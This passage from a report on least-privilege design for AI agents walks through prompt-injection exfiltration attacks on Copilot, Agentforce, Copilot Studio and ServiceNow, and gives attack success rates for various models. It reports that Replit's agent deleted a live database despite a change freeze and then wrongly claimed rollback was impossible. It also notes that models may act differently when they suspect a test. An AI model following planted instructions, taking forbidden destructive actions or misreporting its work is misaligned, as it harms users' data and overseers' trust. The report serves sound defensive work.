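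One answer is to treat the two kinds of error differently. Progent, a design from 2025 that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes briefly, narrows an agent's policy automatically and expands it only with approval. A mistaken narrowing costs some work, and a mistaken expansion has to get past a person. For the supplier's message, a policy on these lines might read:

```
task:     summarise message 8812 for the finance clerk
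expires:  20 minutes after the task starts

allow     read_message(8812)
allow     read_supplier(4417)
allow     save_note(for = finance clerk)

only if the finance clerk approves:
allow     update_bank_details(4417, account = entered by clerk), once

deny      everything else
```

The agent can read the message and the supplier's record, and save a note. If it follows the hidden instructions in the message, the software blocks it from changing the supplier's account number, searching the customer database or sending mail. If the supplier confirms the request by phone, the clerk enters the new account number and approves a single change, which the agent then makes.

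The supplier number in this policy should come from the clerk or from the company's own register. If the drafting model copied it from the message, a stranger could choose which supplier's record the agent may open. The clerk also shouldn't have to rely on the agent's explanation of its reason for requesting more access, because an attacker may have dictated it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building the explanation from facts the issuer holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and what the session has already accessed.

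Another approach is to work out permissions from descriptions of the tools, with less interpretation of the request. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes one such method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. The software searches for a chain of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal. It shows the agent a risky tool only if the tool is on that chain and its authorisation is already in place. For example, an agent summarising an email never sees the tool for sending one.

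Where several chains would work, the software scores each one and chooses the lowest. Each step adds 1 to the score, and a high-risk step adds a further 8 by default. A single deletion therefore scores 9, while a search followed by a read and a check scores 3, so the software chooses the longer, safer chain if both reach the goal.

The method depends on who can supply an authorisation. Iyer and Babu accept one only from a trusted source, such as a user's confirmation or a verification tool, and never from a tool that copies or summarises outside content. On their own benchmark, with seven commercially hosted models, the method eliminated the planted high-risk calls it was designed to stop, and tasks that needed authorisation still finished. When the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation, the protection failed. If the company in the supplier example counted the words "finance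 has approved this" in an email as approval, anyone could gain approval by typing them.

The contracts can also be wrong. Two people labelled the tools by risk and disagreed about some, for instance whether creating a draft carries any risk, and whether changing a calendar event is serious when the event might be a legal deadline. In these cases they chose the higher level, since that only adds a check. The labels apply to tools one at a time, so they don't cover combinations that are dangerous only together. And once the agent has legitimate access to a tool, the method doesn't check what the agent puts into the call, such as the account number in a bank transfer.

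Tools also change after someone has labelled them. OpenAI notes that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and advises companies to block new actions until their owner has reviewed them. Otherwise, a policy that let an agent use "the ticket tool" to summarise tickets in March could let it close them in April.

An owner's fixed limits reduce the harm from all these errors. If the drafting model can only choose from permissions that exclude the customer database, nothing in the supplier's message can lead it to grant access to that database. Broad requests still require broad access. A manager who asks the agent to clear the whole support inbox gives it a task that needs almost every permission in the old standing role until the inbox is clear. The company can have ordinary software start a separate task for each message, with its own session and short policy, so that the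 hidden lines in one supplier's email affect only the work on that email. When a message needs more than its policy allows, OpenAI advises pausing to request a decision, rather than quietly widening the agent's access or leaving staff to find a way round the controls.

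## How much harm read-only access prevents

A read-only agent can't change records but may still leak them, so the value of the restriction depends on whether a company has more reason to fear altered records or leaked ones. Cases from 2025 and 2026 give evidence on both risks.

### Changes that no attacker asked for

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe software and an agent writes it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. At the time, Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system.

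According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. Nobody had planted an instruction telling it to. Lemkin had warned it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but Replit's software had no way to enforce that freeze. Unknown to Lemkin, the development version and the live app also shared one database, so a command that the agent ran during development could destroy real records.

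A read-only credential for the live database would have stopped the deletion whatever its cause, which is an advantage here because the cause is hard to establish. The agent said it had panicked, but it also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he then recovered the data himself, so its account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

The agent needed write access to build an app, so it needed a separate database where mistakes would do little harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation within days, and Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement. The agent can create and modify tables in the development database. It can read the live database through a read replica but can't change it. When the user publishes a new version, Replit's software applies any changes in the database's structure to the live database. Before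 doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval.

The agent's work therefore still reaches live data, but through the kind of separate path that the first position recommends. A user can still lose data on that path, because publishing a version that renames a table drops the table's contents unless the user confirms the rename when prompted. The replica also protects only the database that Replit manages. If the user has connected the app to another database, the agent's access there presumably depends on the credential the user supplied.

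Read-only access fits the Australian gym case of August 2026 less well. A read-only assistant couldn't have removed another customer from the waiting list, but it also couldn't have made the booking its user wanted. It could only have shown the user the timetable and left the booking to them. Permission to create and cancel only its user's bookings would have protected the other customer while letting the assistant do its job. This wouldn't have stopped the assistant from booking too far ahead, which the gym's server should have refused.

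A read-only agent can also contribute to harm by giving people false information. SaaStr thinks the false statement about the rollback nearly prevented the recovery. The agent needed no write permission to make that statement, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

### How data left Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mail, files, calendar and chats and answers questions about them. Although this is mostly reading, researchers have repeatedly found ways to make it send confidential data to an outsider.

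*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an ordinary email. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in it. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data, and the browser sent that data out when it automatically requested the image.

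Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send them an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that the attacker didn't need to log in. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of sites the browser could load images from. The researchers got past all three. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. Willison called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products.

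*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published in June, describes the second attack, which needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions. An image again carried the data out, this time through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already sent the request for the image.

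In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now at the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how they worked. One used an image and Bing. Another had Copilot save a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background processing later opened. The third used Copilot's ability to run code, in a sandbox whose documented block on outbound traffic failed (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

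The numbers in the table below are scores on CVSS, a standard scale of severity from 0 to 10.

| Attack | Data within reach | Outbound channel | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever it had fetched from mail, files and Teams chats | Image request through an approved Microsoft service | 9.3 | Microsoft received the report in January 2025 and had rolled out a fix by the time of disclosure in June |
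| SearchLeak | Mail, meetings and indexed files that the victim could open | Image request through Bing | 6.5, though Microsoft rated it critical | Microsoft changed its own servers, and customers had nothing to install |
| ReLeak | Confidential data from work emails, chats and files | Image request through Bing, link in a saved document, or code | 8.6 for the code route, which Microsoft rated critical | Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September 2026, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November |

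The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes SearchLeak's lower score to the click it required. Copilot had all of the victim's permissions, so the lower score doesn't mean less data was at risk.

These attacks were demonstrations by researchers, whereas Replit's agent deleted a customer's actual data. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, The Next Web reports no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak, and Cato knows of no malicious use of ReLeak. The attacks show what an assistant that can read data can disclose, but not how often this happens. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because a leak is easier to miss than an empty database. Ravia's team could even get Copilot to omit the malicious email from its cited sources.

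New flaws also keep appearing. In August 2026, between SearchLeak and ReLeak, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported a further set called CoSnitch, which Microsoft has also patched. In July, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reported a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and so has some commercial interest in these fears, but the respondents were security leaders who would be held responsible for a leak.

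### Two questions about each operation

A query leaves the customer database unchanged, whether the result goes to a clerk or a thief. The harm from a read depends on where the data goes next, which the database can't detect. Many writes, however, do negligible harm. When an agent saves a draft reply, for example, the worst likely outcome is that somebody has to delete it.

Designers can understand each tool better by asking whether it changes anything and whether using it sends information outside the organisation. The answers for six common tools are as follows.

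| | Information stays inside | Information leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes nothing** | Searching internal tickets; querying a read replica of the customer database | Opening an outside web page |
| **Changes something** | Saving a draft reply; editing a supplier's bank details | Sending mail to a customer |

A read-only rule removes everything in the bottom row, including the harmless draft. It leaves the top row, which is enough to steal data, because an agent can put the result of a database query into a web address it requests. A reviewer who checked the database and web tools separately might approve both.

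Most of the Copilot attacks didn't need a web tool, because the software that displayed the agent's answer sent the data out when it fetched an image. Even if the company in the supplier example takes away the support agent's mail tool, an attacker can still use the hidden lines to instruct the agent to put customers' names into the address of an image in its summary. When the clerk opens the summary, the browser sends the names as it fetches the image. Someone who checked only the agent's list of tools would miss this route.

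A tool's place in the table can also change with the software around it. In ReLeak, saving a document became a way to get data out, because another program opened the link in the document. A strict ban on writing would have blocked that route, but few designers would have considered saving a document dangerous, since it looks like a small internal change, similar to the draft reply. Opening a web page can likewise move to the bottom row. Some emails contain links that confirm an order or cancel a subscription as soon as anyone opens them, so an agent can make a change just by opening a link to read it.

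Read access can also give an attacker a way to change data. Taler lists security codes and password-reset links among the things that SearchLeak could extract. These often stay valid for a few minutes after they arrive, so an attacker who obtains one can take over the victim's account on another service and change whatever the victim could change there. Read-only permissions don't prevent this, because the agent itself changes nothing. A company that lets an agent read a mailbox should therefore consider what an attacker could do with the messages, and keep codes and reset links out of the agent's view if it can.

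The Model Context Protocol's read-only and open-world labels partly answer the two questions. But each label describes only one tool, and even an accurate label on the search tool that supplied the data would not have revealed the leak through the displayed answer or the leak through the saved document. To find such leaks, somebody has to trace the data from the search to the screen, and to any program that handles it afterwards.

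### What can be undone

Disclosure is arguably more worrying than many kinds of change, because a company with a copy of its database can restore deleted records but can't retrieve a customer list from an attacker's server. Lemkin got the data back, but if the agent had sent the same records to a stranger, no rollback would have helped the executives whose details were in them. Microsoft's fixes likewise prevent further leaks but don't recover data that has already leaked.

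Some leaked information stops being useful. A company can replace a leaked password, and a login code expires by itself. But the company can't change its salaries or acquisition plans to make a leaked copy useless.

An organisation can recover from a change only if somebody notices it while a good copy still exists. Replit gives a user who removes a live database by mistake seven days to ask for it back, then deletes it permanently. Staff notice an empty database within minutes, but they may not notice a wrong digit in a supplier's account number until the supplier complains about a missing payment. By then, restoring the whole database to an earlier date would also erase the legitimate work done since, so staff would have to find and correct the single record.

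Many changes also have consequences outside the system that holds the record. The company can restore the supplier's old account number, but the money it has already sent to a fraudster may be gone. In the gym case, the assistant couldn't restore the other customer's place on the waiting list. An assistant also can't take back an email it has sent. These changes deserve at least as much caution as a disclosure, and a read-only rule is most valuable for preventing them.

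Some reads are harder to reverse than some writes, so ranking an agent's actions by reversibility gives a different order of risk from ranking them by read and write. A company can easily remove a label that an agent added to a ticket if it keeps a record of what the agent did, but it may be unable to contain the results of a payroll search once they have leaked. A company that lets an agent read every system but requires approval to label a ticket has probably misplaced some of its caution.

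### Closing the ways out

A defender of read-only access can reply, largely correctly, that the Copilot attacks exploited outbound channels that a company can close. Suppose a read-only agent has no web access, its software shows answers as plain text to the employee who asked and loads no images, and no other program opens links in the agent's output. Planted instructions can still make the agent retrieve the customer list, but the list gets no further than the employee's screen. The main remaining risks are wrong answers and showing employees something they shouldn't see.

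Microsoft had tried to close the channels with link filters, a list of approved image sites and a sandbox for code, but researchers got through each of them. The approved list failed more than once for much the same reason. A trustworthy site may still fetch any address that a visitor supplies, so approving it in effect approves the whole web. Taler advises companies to check their lists for such sites. He also wants software to clean an agent's output before the browser displays any of it, because SearchLeak succeeded in the time between display and cleaning.

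Faisal observes that as Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each ability became another way for data to leave. A company that closed every route in January could have an open one in March without changing any permission, because the vendor had added a feature. If the company blocks routes only after somebody reports them, attackers can use each new one until then. Starting with no outbound access and opening individual routes for stated reasons works better, because a forgotten route then stays closed.

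How far a company can do this depends on who runs the software. If it built the agent itself, it can put the agent on a network with no route to the internet and decide how answers appear. If it bought the assistant, it has to rely largely on the vendor. Ravia's team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak. The customer can still limit what the assistant may read, and The Next Web suggests letting Copilot index less content so that any future flaw exposes less. The company doesn't need to know which channel an attacker will find next, but somebody has to go through the files and withdraw access that employees have accumulated over the years, since Copilot can read whatever they can.

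An agent that answers customers has to send them text, so its outbound channels can't be closed, and any fact it can read may end up in a reply. The protection has to come from limiting what it can read, as with the order lookup that returns only the signed-in customer's own orders. An internal research agent, by contrast, may need to search thousands of contracts, so limiting what it reads would defeat its purpose, but it rarely needs to contact anyone outside the organisation while searching.

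In the supplier example, a policy that lets the agent read only the message and that supplier's record already prevents it from reading the customer list. The company could also have the software show the finance clerk the agent's summary as plain text. If somebody later widened the agent's read access by mistake, customer names could appear in the summary but would not leave the company automatically. The clerk could still forward the summary to the supplier without reading all of it.

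## Whether internal-only agents are out of outsiders' reach

An internal-only agent takes requests only from staff and internal systems, but much of what it reads may come from outside, through sales leads, support tickets, invoices, shared documents and calendar invitations. When an employee asks the agent about one of these, the outsider's text enters its context. The second position depends on keeping strangers' instructions away from agents with internal access, and letting only staff contact the agent may not achieve that. Simonovich's attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot arrived by email. An attack through business records can take longer, because a planted instruction may sit in a database until somebody asks about the record that contains it.

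### Three attacks through one public form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their contacts, deals and correspondence. Its Agentforce platform runs agents on those records. A company can also put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on its public website. When a visitor fills in a name, a company and a question, Salesforce saves the answers as a lead, a record of a possible customer. The visitor needs no account and never communicates with an agent.

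In July 2025 the security company Noma found that an attacker could direct an agent by putting instructions in this form's Description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Salesforce stored the instructions with the rest of the lead. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with that lead, the agent followed the instructions, collected CRM data and put it in the address of an image, which the browser then requested.

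Salesforce restricted the sites from which its pages could load images, but one domain on the approved list had expired. The researchers registered that domain and found the lead data in their server logs (Willison, 2025). Noma named the attack ForcedLeak. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists contacts, sales pipelines, internal communications and historical records among the data at risk. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

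According to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025), Noma reported the flaw on 28 July and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. On 8 September Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, a new control that stops agents from producing links to unapproved domains, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches kept agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. Even with the patches, the agent could still read whatever a stranger typed into the form.

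In April 2026 another security company, Capsule, used the same form in an attack named PipeLeak. The agent retrieved leads with an ordinary CRM function and, unlike in the earlier attack, sent them out by email. One form submission could extract many records at once, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the sending of data by email "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to confirm such actions. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Claw Times reports that Salesforce made confirmation the default for email actions.

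Zenity Labs, the research arm of a third security company, reported the next attack on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September as SalesBleed. When an employee asked the agent to process a fresh lead, the agent again sent data out in the address of an image. The researchers had found a way past Trusted URLs, the control introduced after ForcedLeak. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, explains that the control mishandled certain domain endings and sequences of special characters. The agent could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the data had already left.

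The demonstrated attack extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The agent had a general tool for querying records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Zenity's warning that an attacker could have asked for anything this tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The malicious lead also stayed in the database, so any later request about it could trigger the instructions again.

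SalesBleed could also work in two ways through Slack, the workplace messaging service. Slack fetches a link's address to build a preview, so a link the agent posted could send data out before anyone clicked it. The agent could also post phishing messages in colleagues' discussions without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had started the action. According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack showed more clearly who had started an action, and on 21 September that the whole chain had been fixed. Risky Slack actions now need the user's confirmation by default.

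All three attacks used the same form to reach the agent but sent data out by different routes: an image on an expired domain, an email, and then an image or link that got past the new filter. Each fix addressed the route the researchers had used. Salesforce could hardly stop the agent from reading leads, since processing them was its job. The repeated attacks suggest that an agent like this should count as exposed to outsiders as long as it reads their text, even after the vendor has fixed every reported leak.

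The three cases are much weaker evidence of how often criminals use such routes, because all were researchers' demonstrations. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) found no confirmed misuse of SalesBleed in the published material.

### The same problem on Microsoft's platform

Capsule's April findings also covered Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. In an attack called ShareLeak, an attacker typed instructions into an ordinary field, such as the comments box, on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The software added the submission to the agent's instructions, and the model treated the attacker's text as part of them. The agent then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to the attacker. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not prevent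 the leak.

Microsoft rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and repaired it on its own servers. Claw Times dates the report to 24 November 2025 and the patch to 15 January 2026.

In an earlier Copilot Studio case, Zenity's team reported a data leak in 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix within two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes tests suggesting that the fix was mainly a classifier that now recognised the team's injected text. The team doubted that this made other agents on the platform safe. A filter that recognises one attack gives little assurance against a differently worded one.

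### A reachability test

A company can look for routes like the one through the lead form by drawing a graph of its fields, data stores and agents. A list of the agent's users or permissions would not have revealed that route.

1. Draw a point for each agent and for each place that holds text, such as an inbox, a form, a document or an agent's saved notes. Split database records into fields, because one record may hold an account number entered by finance and a comment typed by a stranger.
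2. Draw an arrow wherever text can move from one point to another. Include scheduled imports, and employees who routinely copy text between systems.
3. Mark every point where someone outside the organisation can write.
4. Follow the arrows from the marked points and mark whatever they lead to, until nothing new gets a mark. Stop at any arrow that carries only numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a preset list.

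Text from outsiders can enter the context of every marked agent, regardless of who is allowed to message it. The company can then check what each of those agents is allowed to read, change and send.

In SalesBleed, a website visitor writes to the form, the form fills the Leads table, and the agent reads the table. The agent can also write to Slack, where its messages reach colleagues and any other agent that reads those channels. A company that had connected a second agent to Slack might have thought that agent was two systems removed from the public website.

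Suppose the outward agent's ticket in the example company still has a free-text summary box. The internal agent reads tickets, works in the billing system and writes notes on suppliers' records. A third agent, which can also search the customer database, reads those notes to prepare a weekly report for managers. In the graph below, double arrows carry free text and single arrows carry only fixed fields.

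```
Before
stranger ==> support inbox ==> outward agent ==> ticket ==> internal agent
internal agent ==> supplier notes ==> reporting agent

After
stranger ==> support inbox ==> outward agent --> ticket --> internal agent
internal agent ==> supplier notes ==> reporting agent
```

Before the change, the marks reach all three agents. The hidden lines in the supplier's message could pass into the ticket summary, then into a note, and then into the context of an agent that can read the customer list. Nobody outside the company can message the reporting agent directly, and its developers may never have thought about the support inbox.

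The company then replaces the summary with a supplier number and a request type chosen from a list. This change protects both the internal agent and the reporting agent, leaving only the outward agent marked. The internal agent still writes notes in free text, but it composes them from the fixed fields and the company's own records, so the reporting agent loses its mark.

That result holds only if the graph is complete. Suppliers can edit their trading name in the supplier portal, and the internal agent sees that name in the billing record. Any supplier with a portal login can therefore send free text to the internal agent, and through its notes to the reporting agent, which adds an arrow to the graph. The company could remove this arrow by having software show the agent only the supplier's number and insert the name when a person views the result. The graph also needs another arrow if the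 internal agent can open the original message through a reference in the ticket, or if a clerk regularly pastes suppliers' emails into its chat window.

The test shows where text can go, but it can't predict whether a model will obey that text. A single arrow can also carry false information, such as a false request type or another supplier's number. In a large company, the first graph may mark almost every agent, but it still shows which arrow to cut first and which marked agents have access they don't need. The company has to redraw the graph when a vendor adds a feature, because a new import or preview can create an arrow that no one at the company approved.

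### When one agent passes instructions to another

A mark means only that an agent could be compromised. Experiments on groups of agents give some idea of how easily an instruction passes intact from one agent to the next.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested systems built with open-source frameworks. In these systems, an agent called the orchestrator divides a user's request among specialist agents. One specialist might read web pages or files, while another can run code. The researchers planted text in content that the reading agent would open and tried to get the system to run an attacker's program.

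With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacks from web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some other combinations of model and orchestrator, they succeeded every time. The attacks could work even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection or refused harmful requests. The reading agent could faithfully report what it had found without obeying it, and the orchestrator might then treat the report as a problem to solve and pass the attacker's code to the agent that could run it. This is a confused deputy problem spread over several agents, each doing something close to its normal job.

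In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described an attack on a commercial product, ServiceNow's software for handling companies' internal requests. The software's Now Assist agents could by default discover and call on one another. AppOmni showed that a user with few privileges could plant text in a record. When a more privileged employee had an agent read that record, the text could make the agent call on a more powerful one to copy data or change other records. The second agent acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the task, not those of the user who had planted the text. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

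ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni advised customers to separate agents into teams by duty and to supervise the powerful ones. The finding was a demonstration without a measured success rate, but it shows why the graph needs arrows between all agents that can call each other, including those that nobody deliberately connected.

Instructions can also spread from one assistant to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built email assistants that looked up old messages when drafting replies. A planted message instructed the assistant to copy the same instructions into its reply. The recipient's assistant stored that reply, retrieved it later and sent the instructions on again. A company's saved mail therefore needs a point in the graph too, with arrows leading in and out.

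Cheng and Tsao's separated email agents did much better, but they faced attacks written for a single assistant, whereas Triedman and colleagues designed their attacks to exploit the handoff. The models and tasks also differed, so the two sets of percentages don't measure the same weakness.

A long chain of summarising agents is a weak filter for injected content, which still appeared in 63.7% of Cheng and Tsao's summaries. If each further summary kept injected content at the same rate, about 41% of it would survive two summaries and 26% would survive three. The real figures could be higher, because text that survives one summary may be the kind that summaries tend to keep.

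Some attacks also got through the short hints in Hu and colleagues' study and passed between the CaMeL agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' study. Together, these studies suggest that an attack can get through at a handoff between agents. How often attacks succeed depends heavily on how much text the handoff carries and on what the receiving agent can do.

### Filtering by author

A company can filter the text an internal-only agent reads according to who wrote it, as Meta suggests for an internal coding agent. If the filter removes every passage by an outsider before the agent sees it, the agent is internal in a much stronger sense than if only staff can message it.

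A filter that hides strangers' text suits an agent that works mainly from material staff have written, such as a company handbook or a private code repository. It is a poor fit for a sales agent because it would hide the leads, which Salesforce's customers wanted the agent to read.

Authorship is also hard to establish, because a database usually records who created an entry, and that person may not have written the text in it. Software that imports web forms may save each entry under an internal account. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a ticket, the ticket system records the employee as the author. A shared document can contain paragraphs by staff and comments by a contractor. In the ServiceNow case, the attacker could have been an employee with a low-level account, and a filter that blocked only outsiders would have let them through.

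The filter is more useful if the company applies it to each field separately. It may then let the supplier's account number through, because only finance can edit that number, but block the trading name on the same record.

### Marking records by origin

A company that can't exclude outsiders' text can label it. Every value from a public form would carry a label showing where it came from, and software would check the label before an agent used the value. CaMeL and FIDES do this while an agent is running. For stored records, the label has to stay attached when the record is saved in a database, exported to a spreadsheet, copied overnight to another system and summarised by a different agent six months later.

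Most of these steps could lose the label. The worst case is when an agent reads marked text and saves its own version in an unmarked field, because the outsider's words then look like the company's. Software can prevent this by giving anything an agent writes the least trusted label among the things it has read. But in a company where agents write many of the notes, that rule would gradually mark most records as untrusted, making the label much less useful. Someone would have to review important records and mark them as trusted again, which brings back manual work the agents were supposed to save.

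A company that starts labelling its records will still have years of older leads and tickets without labels. It would be safest to treat these as outsiders' text, because an agent could still follow an instruction planted years ago.

Labelling a passage as coming from a public form may help, but models don't reliably follow such labels. The label gives stronger protection when software uses it to keep the passage out of the model's context or to refuse a tool call that depends on the passage.

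### Removing free text at handoffs

Fixed fields avoid both difficulties wherever a company can use them. Of the three replies, this one gives the clearest result in the reachability test because it removes an arrow, whereas filters and labels leave the arrow in place and control what travels along it.

The fields have to strictly limit what can be entered. Strangers can type their own text into a lead's name and company fields, even though these look like structured data, and even a short text can occasionally carry an attack. A 42,000-character Description field is far longer than most sales enquiries need, so shortening it would at least rule out long attacks. Every field that accepts words still gets a double arrow, however short it is.

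Sorting an outsider's message into categories also loses some of its meaning. A prospective buyer might write that their current contract ends in March and that their last supplier's software crashed every week, details that no list of categories would capture. The full message still has to be read, and an agent can do that if it has access to little else.

A company using Salesforce's form could give one agent the whole lead, including the description, but no tool for querying other records and no way to send anything out. That agent would choose the prospective customer's size, country and the product it seems to want from fixed lists. A second agent with access to accounts would receive those values and a lead number, and a salesperson could open the original description as plain text. The instructions used in SalesBleed would then have reached an agent whose only customer data was the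 attacker's own submission. The attacker could still make a worthless lead look promising, and a salesperson might waste time following it up.

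## Whether models can be relied on to hold back

Instructions planted in a lead or an email do harm only if a model follows them. If models ignored such instructions and chose the narrowest tool for each job, a company could give one agent wide access and do without most of the extra agents, forms and approvals. Models have become much harder to hijack in the past year. The case for strict separation depends partly on how low the attack success rate has fallen, and on whether it stays low against an attacker who keeps trying.

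### Attack rates in the developers' own tests

Developers publish safety results in a system card that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was unusually detailed. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.43% for that model, about a fortieth as high. Attacks through a browser without safeguards succeeded 80.41% of the time on Opus 4.6 and once in 148 cases on Mythos Preview.

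Rates have continued to fall since then. The table combines these computer-use figures with results from two other tests: a coding test that Digital Applied (2026) took from the Claude Fable 5 system card, and a general test by the security firm Gray Swan that The Decoder reported.

| Test | Attempts | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 1 | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
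| Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |

In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that attacks never succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent might meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

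Whether a model holds back depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 often gave way on a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly misjudge how the same model behaves in a browser.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic audited the model's behaviour and inspected its internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, it found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this had affected a real choice. The share for Opus 5 was 32%. These weren't prompt injection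 tests, and the post criticises Anthropic for not saying how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, attacks will succeed more often in a real inbox than in the tests reported in a system card.

### An outside test built on office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, gives higher rates. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while an attacker tries to steal data or install ransomware. All the models ran at medium effort. The results are labelled "k=5", which in tests like this usually means five runs of each case.

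| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test doesn't show which is more resistant. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real, and the gap between either of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro certainly is. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's figures support this, falling from 33.3% for Sol to 7.6% for Astra.

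PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits if companies worry about these attacks. It also advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. That is a reason to treat the rates as the result of a deliberate search for attacks that work, not as an estimate of what an ordinary company will face, although real attackers also search deliberately. PromptArmor argues that older benchmarks rely on simplified tasks and outdated attacks. The results for Opus 5 give this some support, since the attack success rate was 0% in Anthropic's browser scenarios and 2.0% in Gray Swan's test, but 10.0% in PromptArmor's benchmark.

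These tests use different tasks, attacks and software around the model, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which difference accounts for the gap. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time. Until more tests work that way, a company learns most from attacking its own agent with its own tools.

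### What happens when attackers keep trying

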